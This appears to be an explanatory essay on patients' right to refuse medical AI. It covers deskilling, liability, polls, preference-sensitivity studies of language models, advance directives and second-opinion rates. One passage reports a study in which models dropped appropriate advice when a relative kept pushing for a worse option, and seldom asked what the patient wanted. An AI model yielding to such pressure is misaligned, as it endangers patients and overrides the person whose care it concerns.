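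Safety rules alone can't protect a patient's right to refuse AI. A regulator can establish that a product is accurate enough to sell, but not that a particular patient wants it used on her. Withdrawing consent helps her only if the clinic can offer something else, and *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* likewise argues that a right to refuse is meaningful only if a clinically reasonable alternative exists.

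### Switching AI off for one patient

Whether an alternative exists depends largely on where the AI sits. Products and hospitals differ, but the usual position is roughly this:

| Where the AI is | Can staff switch it off for one patient? | Who must act | What happens to data already processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner, where AI helps build the image | Sometimes, by choosing an older method | The technologist, preferably before the scan | Staff can rebuild the image only while the scanner still holds the raw measurements |
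| Worklist, where AI decides which scans come first | Yes, if the hospital can keep her scan from reaching the software | Imaging IT staff | The flag or rating usually stays in the archive |
| Record system, where AI calculates risk scores | Rarely, though staff can ignore the score | The IT department or the vendor | Old scores stay, and staff may already have acted on them |
| Note-taking tool | Yes | The doctor, by not starting the recording | The company may delete the audio, but a signed note stays in her record |

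Refusing the note-taking tool is easy, because Ruth's doctor can type the notes instead. Timing matters more with the scanner. Some MRI machines take fewer measurements and use AI to fill in the rest, which shortens the scan. A patient who doesn't want this must object before the scan, because the machine never takes the missing measurements. She may then have to lie still for longer.

Taking Ruth's scan out of the worklist software wouldn't stop the software from affecting her care. If it moves suspected emergencies to the front, her unrated scan waits behind them, so her place in the queue depends on how the software rated everyone else's scans. A person would have to read her referral and set its priority by hand.

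Her first scan creates another problem. The radiologist needs the old images to judge whether the nodule has grown, but the old report contains the AI's opinion, "probable cancer". Anyone who reads the report receives that opinion, even with the software off. To prevent this, the clinic would have to send the earlier images without the rating or the report, which is possible, but somebody has to think of it.

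Deleting what the AI has already produced is harder still. American privacy rules let a patient ask a hospital to restrict how it uses her information for treatment, but the hospital can usually refuse. If a company has trained a model on her scan, it can delete its copy of the scan without changing the model. Ruth would need to ask before her scan whether it would be used to train a model, and the person at the front desk probably wouldn't know.

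*Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* has practical advice for doctors whose patients refuse large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots and many note-taking tools. The doctor should first find out what the patient means and what worries her. The doctor should then tell her whether an LLM contributes materially to her care and whether information that identifies her goes to an outside company. They should also work out which uses they can safely avoid and explain the consequences, such as a slower review or a transfer to another service. She shouldn't lose care that she would otherwise get because she refuses, but the hospital doesn't necessarily have to maintain a complete second system without AI.

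The most useful step is probably to ask what the patient objects to. Someone who says "no AI" may only mean that she doesn't want a company to have a recording of her talking about her marriage. A clinic can agree to that in seconds. If the clinic treats every objection as a demand for care without any software, it will turn down requests it could easily have met.

### What refusal costs

The obvious danger of refusing the AI is a worse diagnosis. The size of this risk varies by product, and sometimes it is hard to tell whether the AI helps at all. Colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, is one of the better-studied cases. In a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, by 8.1 percentage points, but many observational studies have found no such benefit. A patient deciding whether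 to refuse needs to know how much the specific tool improves diagnosis, ideally at her own clinic, and many clinics won't have that figure.

If the clinic has good evidence that the AI catches more cancers, the doctor should tell her before accepting her refusal. Under *Truman v. Thomas*, doctors have a duty to explain the risks of declining a test. Nobody has settled whether that duty extends to declining software that reads the test, but the reasoning applies well enough.

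In *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, a pilot survey of attitudes to AI in care, many respondents thought patients should be able to reject AI even when that was unwise. One compared such patients to people who oppose vaccines and might make their own care worse. Another worried, reasonably, that professionals would use consent to shift responsibility for AI onto patients. A signature accepting or refusing the software shouldn't excuse a hospital that bought a bad product or a radiologist who read the scan carelessly.

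Refusal can also affect other patients. In a screening programme run like the Swedish mammography trial, a woman at low risk who refused the software would need a second radiologist to read her scan. One such request would hardly matter, but a thousand in a country short of radiologists would lengthen the wait for everyone, which makes the reply's limits on cost and on harm to other patients persuasive here. Charging patients for the extra reading would solve the hospital's problem, but it would also limit human-only care to people who could afford it.

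Delay is hardest on patients who have no doctor to go back to. If a Doctronic user in Utah has no doctor of her own, her ability to refuse the AI and still receive care depends on the doctor the company can put on a video call.

### Whether doctors can still work without AI

A hospital willing to provide human-only care still needs staff who are good at it. One respondent in the PEG-AI survey asked what would happen to the right to refuse if AI reporting of scans became normal and humans lost the skill to do it. The best-known evidence on this loss of skill comes from colonoscopy.

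Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marks suspected growths on the screen while the doctor works. The clinics were taking part in a randomised trial in which the system switched itself on for some days and off for others, so the same doctors worked with and without it. This shows how simple switching the AI off can be. In principle, a patient could have avoided it by coming on a day when it was off, but the trial had a waiver of consent and patients had no say.

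The researchers reviewed colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and after the software arrived. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each clinic, when doctors were still getting used to the software. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Period | AI during the procedure | Patients | Share with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
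| Before the clinics had AI | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| After | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall of six percentage points in unaided detection was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points) and remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Patients examined on days without AI were less likely to have an adenoma detected than patients examined on AI days or patients at the same clinics a few months earlier. Taken at face value, this puts anyone who refuses AI at a disadvantage. Detection with AI was also no better than unaided detection had been in that earlier period. The researchers suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated AI's benefit by comparing it with doctors whose unaided detection AI had already made worse.

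But the before-and-after comparison wasn't randomised, and a lot changed at those clinics besides the software. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients off their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, but the researchers couldn't check this because they had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their looking. The fall was also largest at the two clinics that had started with the highest detection rates, a pattern that chance alone can produce. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy barely changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, cautioned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against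 concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

It would also be odd for doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to lose a skill in three months. A lapse of attention seems more likely, and Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. The cause makes no difference that day to a patient who refuses the AI, but attention should be easier to restore than a lost skill.

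Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) replied in a letter with the same title that the result was not a reason to retreat from AI. They described a "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise less of what a tool does reliably and focus on other parts of the job. They considered this unsafe only when institutions let the remaining human skills lapse. They wanted hospitals to measure performance separately with and without AI, and to schedule regular practice with the AI off. In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov were more worried about trainees, who may learn to watch for the software's markings and never learn to search for polyps themselves.

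The reply to the letters describes the study as hypothesis-generating and calls for rigorous trials. That description is about right, since one observational study of 19 doctors doesn't establish that AI is eroding medical skill. But hospitals can start measuring how well doctors perform without AI before those trials are done. Having doctors practice with the AI off would also keep human-only care available to patients who ask for it, and treating those patients would provide a little of that practice.

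### Liability for departing from AI advice

A doctor who can work well without AI may still be afraid to, because if the patient is harmed, a lawyer can point out that the software was right.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment, published in *NEJM AI*, in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how jurors might respond to lawsuits against radiologists. More than 1,300 members of the public judged two invented cases, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed abnormality in the chest. The researchers varied what they told participants about AI.

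In the brain bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when AI wasn't mentioned. Half did when both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when only the radiologist had missed it. When both had missed it, telling participants how often the AI wrongly clears a scan reduced support for the patient from half to a third. Bernstein said that knowing AI is imperfect also made people more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it.

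The order of reading also matters. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a follow-up with nearly 300 mock jurors, in which the AI flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist wrongly overruled it. When the radiologist read the scan only after seeing the AI's result, 75% of jurors held the radiologist liable, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after. So a doctor who looks at Ruth's scan before seeing the rating may be protecting herself as well as Ruth.

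Jurors' views of a doctor who rejects AI advice are likely to depend on what the AI recommended. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) gave American and German adults and German physicians a case about a cancer patient harmed by her chemotherapy dose. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, participants thought it less reasonable for the doctor to reject the advice than to accept it. Americans rated acceptance 5.45 out of 7 and rejection 4.74. When the AI had recommended an unusual dose, participants rated accepting and rejecting about equally reasonable. Rejecting AI advice therefore looks worst when it also means departing from ordinary care. Waiting three months with a nodule like Ruth's is within the guidelines, which should make it easier to defend.

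In these experiments, the doctor had the AI's answer and the patient hadn't refused it. If Ruth keeps the software off her scan, her doctor has no AI finding to contradict, and the closest comparison may be the 56% who sided with the patient when AI never came up. That figure could understate the doctor's legal risk, because Ruth's lawyer could run the software on the stored images years later and show the jury what it would have flagged.

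A patient's informed refusal ought to help the doctor if she later sues. In *Schneider v. Revici* (1987), Edith Schneider had a lump in her breast, declined the biopsy that other doctors advised, and chose an unconventional treatment from Emanuel Revici. The cancer spread, and she sued him. The federal appeals court in New York held that the jury should have considered whether she had knowingly accepted the risk, which would have been a complete defence. A doctor who respects a refusal of AI should therefore record what the patient refused and what she was told about the risk, though the note wouldn't excuse a careless reading.

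A doctor who leaves the AI off without asking the patient runs a greater risk of liability, at least once the tool has been shown to work. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington's highest court found eye doctors negligent for not giving a young patient a simple pressure test for glaucoma, although the profession didn't routinely test people under 40. Few courts have followed that decision, but if an AI tool became cheap, accurate and safe enough, a patient's lawyer would cite *Helling*.

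### What patients accept

Most patients don't seem to want AI out of their care altogether. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) describes a November 2026 Gallup poll in which over half of American adults were comfortable with AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions if a clinician could review and override them. *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect* (Yesil, 2026) reports that only 36% of primary care clinicians believed their patients were comfortable with such decisions, 20 points below the patients' own figure.

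*Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026) reports that 60% of respondents to a Pew survey a few weeks earlier said they would be uncomfortable if their provider relied on AI for their diagnosis and treatment. The wording probably explains much of the apparent contradiction with Gallup's results. Gallup's respondents were picturing a clinician who could overrule the AI, while "relied on" suggests one who wouldn't.

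For many people, then, a doctor with real power to overrule the AI may be enough, and hospitals could keep human-only care for the smaller number who insist on it. But the mock jurors were hardest on doctors who looked at the AI's finding and disagreed, and patients who accept the AI because a doctor can overrule it are counting on such a doctor. The polls also don't show how many patients would still refuse the AI after hearing that refusing meant a longer wait or a greater chance of a missed cancer. A hospital would need that number to decide how many radiologists to keep in practice.

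## Whether AI recommendations respond to what patients want

If the polls are right, most patients will accept AI in their care as long as a doctor can overrule it. They care more about whether its recommendations take account of what they want. Ruth is afraid of a collapsed lung and would accept some risk of a later diagnosis to avoid one. If software recommends a biopsy whenever the probability of cancer is above a set threshold, that threshold in effect already fixes how many collapsed lungs are acceptable to find one cancer three months sooner.

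### Value judgments inside a ranking

In a hypothetical example, one cancer drug gives patients an average of 24 months of life with severe side effects, and another gives 20 months with few. Software that ranks by survival would rank the first drug higher. But a patient might value a month with severe side effects at only 0.7 of an ordinary month. For her, the first drug is worth 16.8 months (24 × 0.7) and the second about 20. Anyone who values such a month at less than 0.83 (20 ÷ 24) of an ordinary one would also choose the second drug, even if they accepted all the medical facts.

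Her choice will still look like a mistake. The first drug is at the top of the screen, her record shows that she declined the recommended treatment, and the next doctor sees someone who gave up four months of life. If the hospital judges the software by how often people follow its first choice, her refusal also counts as a failure.

Watson for Oncology, a since-discontinued IBM product, sorted cancer treatments into green, amber and red groups and ranked them by disease-free survival, the time patients live without the cancer coming back. In *Computer knows best?* (McDougall, 2019), the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall objected that this goal was the same for every patient and that nobody had told patients about it. A doctor could still discuss the list with the patient, but the patient's values would then enter only as a reaction to a ranking based on someone else's. McDougall wanted *value-flexible*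 systems, in which the patient's goals drive the ranking from the start. She thought such systems could even improve on ordinary practice, since many doctors never ask patients about their goals.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci replied that McDougall had overlooked how machine learning could personalise medicine, and had confused giving advice with making decisions. He argued that Watson only advised, so doctors and patients kept their authority. McDougall's *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* (2019) answered that she had described opportunities as well as risks and wasn't predicting a technological apocalypse.

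The distinction between advice and decisions is sound, but it doesn't solve the problem. In *Ethics of medical AI*, Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela concede that Watson supported decisions partly by producing its own ranked answers, so its influence could be anything from very little to full control. They also report that researchers tested Watson by checking its agreement with cancer specialists. In two early studies, overall agreement ranged from 76% to 96% depending on the cancer, and a specialist's choice counted as a match even if Watson had only put it in the "for consideration" group. A system could score perfectly on such a test even if nobody had asked patients what they wanted.

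*Watson, autonomy and value flexibility* (Debrabander and Mertes, 2021) suggested a better measure, value-congruence, which made a philosophical dispute testable. It means checking whether the treatment matches what the patient says matters to her, and researchers already use it for the leaflets and videos that help patients choose between treatments.

### Basu's experiment

*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested how far large language models change their advice when a patient states a preference. The cases came from 98,759 notes on patients with Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. A program picked out 69 notes in which preferences seemed to matter and produced 22 short cases. The main experiment used two of these, one about a patient having chemotherapy and one about a patient with chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

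Each of the two cases had 13 versions. Twelve added a statement from the patient, with two opposing statements on each of six subjects: quality or length of life, risk, cost, the burden of treatment, natural or conventional remedies, and how much the patient wanted to decide for herself. The thirteenth gave no preference. Four models answered every version once, for a total of 104 trials (2 × 13 × 4). In each trial, the model made a recommendation and rated the recommendation's aggressiveness from 1 to 5.

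Basu's *value sensitivity index* measures how far that rating moved:

index = |rating with the statement − rating with no preference| ÷ 4

The largest change the scale allows is four points, so a model that moves one point, whether from 3 to 2 or from 3 to 4, scores 0.25. Because the index ignores direction, Basu looked separately at the eight statements that implied a direction and counted how often the rating moved that way.

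| Model | Rating with no preference | Average shift, in points | Index | Moved as expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.10 | 0.27 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 6 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.62 | 0.16 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 5 of 8 |

The models shifted by 0.5 to 1.1 points out of 4, or 13% to 27% of the possible range. Basu's text also gives the figure as 3% to 7%, which doesn't fit the index and seems to come from dividing by four twice.

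All four models reported acknowledging the patient's values whenever she stated any. Basu warns that this kind of reassurance can hide advice that has barely changed. The warning is fair, but the acknowledgment was only a true-or-false field in the model's answer, and the models had instructions to take preferences into account, so an answer of "false" would have been surprising.

The index also makes the models look less responsive than they were. Claude and Gemini started at 2, so they could fall by only one point, which limited their index score for any request for gentler treatment to 0.25. Even so, their responses were uneven. Both rose by two points when the patient put length of life first, but when she put quality of life first, Claude fell by half a point and Gemini didn't move. DeepSeek fell by two points, to the bottom of the scale. The downward shifts are the most relevant to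 refusal, because patients who refuse treatment usually want less of it.

Statements about autonomy produced the smallest average shift, 0.09, but this is weak evidence that the models ignore what patients want. In one of the two statements, the patient asked to hear all the options, and in the other, the patient asked the doctor to decide. Neither request implies more or less aggressive treatment, and Basu hadn't expected the rating to change. Counting the options each model offered would have been a better test. The models' responses included that number, but none of Basu's four measures used it.

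Basu also tested six changes to GPT-5.2's instructions, using only the heart case. Making the model score each treatment against several criteria, or state its own default leanings first, raised the number of correct shifts from four to five out of eight. Making it list the patient's values before answering slightly reduced its sensitivity. None of the changes had a statistically significant effect.

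This was a pilot study, as Basu says. It used two cases and ran each version once. The four models rated their own advice, no clinician checked the ratings, and newer models have since replaced all four. No patient in the study refused anything outright. It is decent evidence that a model can mention a patient's preference but hardly act on it, but it doesn't show how today's products treat a patient like Ruth.

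### Other tests of how models weigh autonomy

*PRINCIPLISMQA* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and much larger test, seems to point the other way. Across its 3,648 medical ethics questions, most models scored higher on autonomy (respecting the patient's choices) than on beneficence (doing what is best for the patient's health). The gap comes from the multiple-choice questions, where GPT-4.1 scored 80% on autonomy and 51% on beneficence. On the open-ended cases, which are closer to giving advice, it scored 71% and 72%. Models also earn points on those cases for discussing the right considerations, which Basu's models did too.

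The order even reverses in *MedConstBench* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Ten openly available models answered 400 clinical dilemmas and then graded one another. They averaged 1.64 out of 2 for autonomy and 1.89 for beneficence. The two tests used different questions and marking schemes, so neither ranking is strong evidence about the models themselves.

The more useful result from Yang and colleagues is that the instructions an organisation gives a model when installing it can raise or lower its autonomy score on these dilemmas. Instructions based on World Health Organization guidance raised the score for nine of the ten models but cut it from 1.52 to 1.26 for the other, Llama-3-8B. A "first, do no harm" instruction lowered it for eight of the ten. A hospital could add such an instruction with good intentions and get a system whose recommendations respond less to what patients want.

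Testing which option a model chooses reveals more than grading what it writes about the options. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 dilemmas for *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, each with two medically reasonable answers, such as holding a psychiatric patient against her will or letting her go. Twelve models answered each dilemma ten times, and 25 American physicians answered once. The physicians often disagreed, with no more than 70% choosing the same answer in 24 of the 50 dilemmas. The models usually discussed the values on both sides, but in about four cases out of five they gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten.

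The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight each decision-maker gave to autonomy, beneficence, avoiding harm and fairness. A model gets a higher weight for autonomy if it keeps choosing the option that respects the patient's wishes, even when that option is worse for the other values. The physicians as a group gave autonomy 43.7% of the total weight. Four models, including GPT-5.2, gave it between 6.1% and 12.8%, and the other eight were within the range of individual physicians. These percentages depend on how the options were labelled by the value they serve, and when other physicians relabelled the cases, only six of the twelve models kept the same top value. The gap between those four models and the physicians is more reliable than the exact figures.

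In a further check on three models, Chandak and colleagues rewrote the sentences in each case that expressed the values at stake. Rewording them changed the answer less than 9% of the time, and reversing their meaning changed it 23% of the time. So the models responded to the content, as Basu's did, but more than three-quarters of their answers stayed the same after the reversal. Some of those answers should have stayed the same, since a patient's wishes don't settle every dilemma.

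AI recommendations may also depend on who makes the decision. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 208 cases. In the GPT models, the odds of choosing the option that favoured autonomy were 5.71 times higher when the decision-maker was an individual than when it was a committee. If that holds up, an insurer's review panel and a patient could describe the same situation to the same model and get different advice. But each case came with its own decision-maker, and committee cases tend to be about sharing scarce resources, so the difference may come from the cases themselves. The study didn't replace the committee with a patient while keeping the rest of the case the same, which would be the obvious next experiment.

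### When someone else speaks for the patient

In Basu's experiment, the patient's preference appeared once, in a query from a doctor. Models change their recommendations much more readily when the person who wants something keeps asking for it. For *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) built 450 cases from clinical guidance on older adults, children and animals. A second model played a relative or pet owner and, in some conversations, spent up to five exchanges pushing for a worse option than the guidance supported.

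Among cases that a model had answered appropriately when nobody pushed, pushing raised the share ending in inappropriate advice by 10 to 51 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with neutral follow-up questions. Claude Sonnet 5 gave inappropriate advice in 7% of cases at its first reply and in 42% by its second. An AI judge scored the advice and may have overstated the effect. In a sample that two medical trainees also reviewed, the judge found a gap of 47 points between pushing and neutral questions, while the trainees found gaps of 20 and 17 points.

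In 112 of the elder-care cases, the researchers had the same request come either from the patient or from her adult child. Inappropriate advice rose by 35.4 points when the patient asked and 33.4 when the child did, a difference that chance could easily explain. The law lets a capable patient choose a medically worse option for herself, but it doesn't let her child choose it for her. When the child was asking, the models seldom asked what the patient wanted or suggested finding out. They did so in 12.6% of the replies where the advice first became inappropriate and in 17.5% of the final replies where it had stayed appropriate.

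The scoring has the same flaw, because it counts going along with the patient's own inferior choice as a failure. Training a model to do well on this test could produce one that argues with patients who refuse. In the children's cases, adding an instruction to put the patient's care first cut failures from 57% to 42% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 40% to 32% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Patients who have lost capacity

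A patient who has lost capacity can't correct her son or the software, but she may have left instructions. In England and Wales, an adult can refuse a treatment in advance, and the refusal binds doctors if it is valid and covers the situation. A refusal of life-sustaining treatment must also be written, witnessed, and state that it applies even if the patient's life is at risk. American states recognise living wills and let people appoint someone to decide for them. In a 2017 *Health Affairs* review of 150 studies, Yadav and colleagues found that only about 37% of American adults had made an advance directive of any kind.

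Written refusals also go out of date. In the English case *HE v A Hospital NHS Trust* (2003), a young Jehovah's Witness had signed a refusal of blood transfusions. By the time she was unconscious and needed blood, she was engaged to a Muslim man and, according to her father, had given up her faith. The judge ruled that the refusal no longer applied. Software that finds an advance refusal should therefore show it to the doctor at once, with its date, and leave people to judge whether it still applies.

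When patients leave no instructions, relatives usually have to work out what they would have chosen. A 2006 review by Shalowitz and colleagues found that surrogates predicted patients' choices correctly only 68% of the time. Annette Rid and David Wendler had proposed helping them with a statistical prediction of what similar patients want. In 2024, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues argued in the *American Journal of Bioethics* that a *personalized patient preference predictor* was feasible and desirable, but they didn't test one. It would be a language model trained on material such as the patient's emails, social media posts and past treatment decisions, and doctors and relatives could ask it what the patient would probably have wanted.

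Critics of the statistical version, among them the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, had compared it to convicting someone because of the group she belongs to. Even a correct guess based on a patient's age and sex would have nothing to do with her reasons. The personalised version answers this objection fairly well because it draws on what she said and did herself. It is a weaker answer to Jakob Mainz, who pointed out that some people would prefer that no algorithm predict their preferences, a wish that a system meant to honour patients' wishes would also have to respect.

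The practical problems seem harder to me than the philosophical ones.

People rarely discuss treatments such as ventilation in their emails, and they write for an audience. Old messages, like the old refusal in *HE*, may no longer reflect what the patient wants. Researchers could test predictions of patients' preferences only on people who can still state them, and people often change their minds about treatment once they are ill. The models in Basu's experiment changed their recommendations only modestly even when the query stated the patient's preference, so inferring one from years of correspondence would probably be difficult, although training on a patient's own words might help.

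A predictor might still help relatives who have no other evidence of what the patient would want, provided the patient agreed to its use beforehand and it never overrides a valid written refusal. Asking more patients what they want while they can still answer would be simpler and probably more accurate.

### Design requirements for respecting a refusal

Hospitals can test for much of this before they buy a system. They can run the same case twice, changing only what the patient wants, and have clinicians judge whether the advice changed as it should. The test should include outright refusals, which Basu's didn't, and should use the exact instructions the hospital plans to give the system. It should also vary who is speaking, because the system should treat a patient's refusal differently from her son's.

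Whenever a system recommends a treatment, it should show the option of no treatment, or of waiting, beside it and in the same detail. For Ruth, that means showing the chance that the nodule is cancer, the risks of waiting three months, and how often a biopsy collapses a lung. The screen should also state the goal used to rank the options, such as "ranked by expected survival", and let the doctor rank them again by a goal the patient chooses. When waiting is unreasonable, the system should make that plain but still list it, because the patient is entitled to make the choice.

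If Ruth declines, her record needs more than "refused biopsy". A useful entry would read something like this:

- **Declined:** needle biopsy of the lung nodule
- **Told about:** the danger of an untreated cancer, the risk of a collapsed lung, and the alternatives
- **Reason, if she wants to give one:** fear of a collapsed lung
- **View of the diagnosis:** accepts that it may be cancer
- **Plan:** repeat scan in three months, and discuss a biopsy again if the nodule has grown

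The reason has to be optional, but recording it helps, since a fear of needles, a worry about cost and a distrust of the software call for different responses. If cost kept Rena Truman from her smear test, a note of it might have led somebody to waive the fee. The line about the diagnosis stops the next doctor from assuming that the patient misunderstood it. Other software that reads the record should treat the entry as a decision, not a gap in care, or it will keep generating reminders.

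Once Ruth has made an informed refusal, the system shouldn't press her again unless there are new facts, such as growth on the repeat scan, new symptoms, a safer way of taking the sample, or the discovery that nobody had properly explained the risk of waiting. Any further prompt should state what has changed. A doctor who keeps asking gets tired and perhaps embarrassed, but an automated system can easily repeat a message, and some patients will eventually give in just to make it stop. Ruth can change her mind for no reason, so she also needs an easy way to reopen the question herself.

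## How often second opinions change a diagnosis

Ruth has declined the biopsy, but she may still want another radiologist to tell her whether the nodule looks like cancer. Before she pays for that, she might ask how often a second doctor disagrees with the first. Published estimates range from about 1% to more than 50%. Much of that variation comes from which patients the researchers studied and what they counted as a change.

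### The main studies

The best-known figure comes from the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group that sees many puzzling cases. *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (Van Such, Lohr, Beckman and colleagues, 2017) reviewed the records of 286 patients whom primary care clinicians had referred to Mayo's general internal medicine division in 2009 and 2010, and compared each referral diagnosis with Mayo's final diagnosis. The two matched in 12% of cases. In 66% the final diagnosis was a better-defined version of the original, and in 21% it was distinctly different.

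Later accounts exaggerated these findings. Mayo Clinic's *Why second opinions are good for patients* (2017), a script for a short news video, told viewers that only about one patient in ten had the original diagnosis confirmed. The Philadelphia Inquirer went further with the headline *20 percent of patients with serious conditions are first misdiagnosed, study says*. But a family doctor who refers a patient with "joint pain, cause unclear" hasn't made a mistake if the specialist then diagnoses rheumatoid arthritis. Many of these patients were also at Mayo because someone was already unsure what was wrong, so the 21% figure can't be generalized to everyone with a serious condition.

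The figure was much lower at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore. When another hospital sent it a patient for treatment, its pathologists had to re-examine the tissue slides first, whether or not anyone doubted the diagnosis. *Mandatory second opinion surgical pathology at a large referral hospital* (1999) covers 6,171 such cases over 21 months. The diagnosis changed in 86 of them (1.4%), counting only changes that made a major difference to treatment or prognosis. Most of the 86 involved a switch between benign and malignant or a different type of tumour.

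Other slide reviews have found similar rates. *Diagnostic discrepancies in mandatory slide review of extradepartmental head and neck cases* (Mehrad, Chernock and colleagues, 2015) gives a range of roughly 0.6% to 5.8% of patients in earlier work. Although 1.4% is a small share, the 86 patients included people who, if the second pathologist was right, were about to have cancer treatment they didn't need or go without treatment they did need.

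Neither study is about patients who ask for a second opinion themselves. Payne and colleagues reviewed the research on those patients in a 2014 *Mayo Clinic Proceedings* paper and found that 10% to 62% of second opinions led to a major change in diagnosis, treatment or prognosis. Advice about treatment changed more often than the diagnosis did.

Meyer and colleagues (2015) found the same pattern in one large American programme, in which 6,791 patients asked for a second opinion. The diagnosis changed for 14.8% and the treatment for 37.4%. According to *Patient-initiated second medical consultations*, a later systematic review, the programme's doctors confirmed 56.8% of diagnoses and clarified another 17%.

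The newest review, *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* (Jahanzeb, 2026), gathered 60 papers on cancer. First and second opinions differed in anywhere from 5% to 69% of cases, a range so wide that Jahanzeb drew no firm conclusions from it. In *Clinical value of second opinions in oncology*, one of the more careful American studies, reviewers separately judged whether each of 120 diagnoses had changed in a clinically important way, and they almost always agreed with each other. Outside cancer, *Second opinion for degenerative spinal conditions* compared a first surgeon's diagnosis with one that a rehabilitation doctor and an orthopaedic surgeon had reached together.

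| Study | Cases | Reason for the second opinion | Diagnosis changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins slide review | 6,171 | Hospital rule for every referred patient | 1.4% |
| Dutch lung cancer study, in Jahanzeb | 188 | Patients asked | 9% |
| *Clinical value of second opinions in oncology* | 120 | Patients asked | 11% |
| Meyer and colleagues | 6,791 | Patients asked | 14.8% |
| Van Such and colleagues | 286 | Primary care clinicians wanted specialist input | 21% |
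| American breast-imaging study, in Jahanzeb | 176 lesions | Patients asked, before any cancer diagnosis | 47% |
| *Second opinion for degenerative spinal conditions* | 485 | Referral after a surgeon's first opinion | 47% |

### Why the rates differ so widely

How often a second opinion changes a diagnosis probably depends most on which cases are reviewed. A hospital that checks every slide mostly checks easy ones, while a doctor who asks for help has usually chosen a case that worries her. Who asks for the review may matter too. Jahanzeb cites a study of 684 men with prostate cancer in which the diagnosis changed in 41.4% of cases when a urologist had requested the second opinion and in 25% when the patient had. This may be because urologists are better at spotting a borderline biopsy report.

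Patients with unexplained symptoms usually don't get a diagnosis from a second opinion, though. In *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine*, 147 of 173 patients arrived without a diagnosis, and only 21 of those 147 received one. Of the 26 who already had a diagnosis, two got a new one.

The rate within a single study can vary several-fold depending on what counts as a change. Mayo's rate rises from 21% to 87% if refined diagnoses are included. The Johns Hopkins rate would have been higher if the researchers had counted changes in a tumour's grade or stage. Second opinions changed the diagnosis for 9% of the Dutch lung cancer patients, the stage for 13% and the recommended treatment for 37%.

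The two sides in the spinal study also disagreed more often about treatment than about diagnosis. They agreed on the diagnosis for 53% of patients. According to *Second opinions for spinal surgery*, a review that includes the study, they agreed about the need for surgery in 34% of the cases compared, and on the same operation in 16%.

Diagnosis is also harder in some parts of medicine than in others. At Johns Hopkins, the pathologists changed 0.6% of diagnoses for the lung, 5.1% for the female reproductive tract, and 9.5% for the membranes that line the chest and abdomen. *Assessing the value of second opinion pathology review* found major disagreement in 1% of cases overall, but some disagreement in 15.3% of needle samples from the thyroid, which contain only a few cells. In *The value of a specialized second-opinion pathological diagnosis*, specialists re-examined 138 growths from the mouth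 and jaw and changed 43% of the diagnoses enough to affect the patient's care or outlook. Specialty doesn't fully explain these differences, because another spinal study in the same review found 96% agreement on diagnosis.

Finally, the second doctor often knows more than the first did, because weeks have passed, the disease may have progressed, and new test results have come back. A Mayo specialist who orders a scan and finds the cause of a patient's pain has changed the diagnosis, but the family doctor may have made a sensible guess from the information available at the time. Slide reviews avoid most of this problem because both pathologists look at the same tissue. In the American cancer study, nine diagnoses changed among the 90 patients with bowel, lung, or head and neck cancer. Five of these changes came from re-reading old scans, and none came from re-reading old slides.

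Ruth wants somebody to re-read an existing scan, so the Mayo figure is a poor guide for her. The Dutch lung figure isn't much better, because those patients had already had a cancer work-up. The nearest comparison may be a 2010 study in *Radiology* by Zan, Yousem and colleagues, in which specialists at Johns Hopkins re-read about 4,500 brain and spine scans from other hospitals. They disagreed with the original report in a clinically important way in 7.7% of cases. But those scans were of a different part of the body, and radiologists probably disagree more often about a nodule that could be a tumour or an old scar than about the average scan.

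### A changed diagnosis may be the wrong one

All these percentages measure how often the second doctor disagreed with the first. They are not the first doctor's error rate, because the second doctor can also be wrong.

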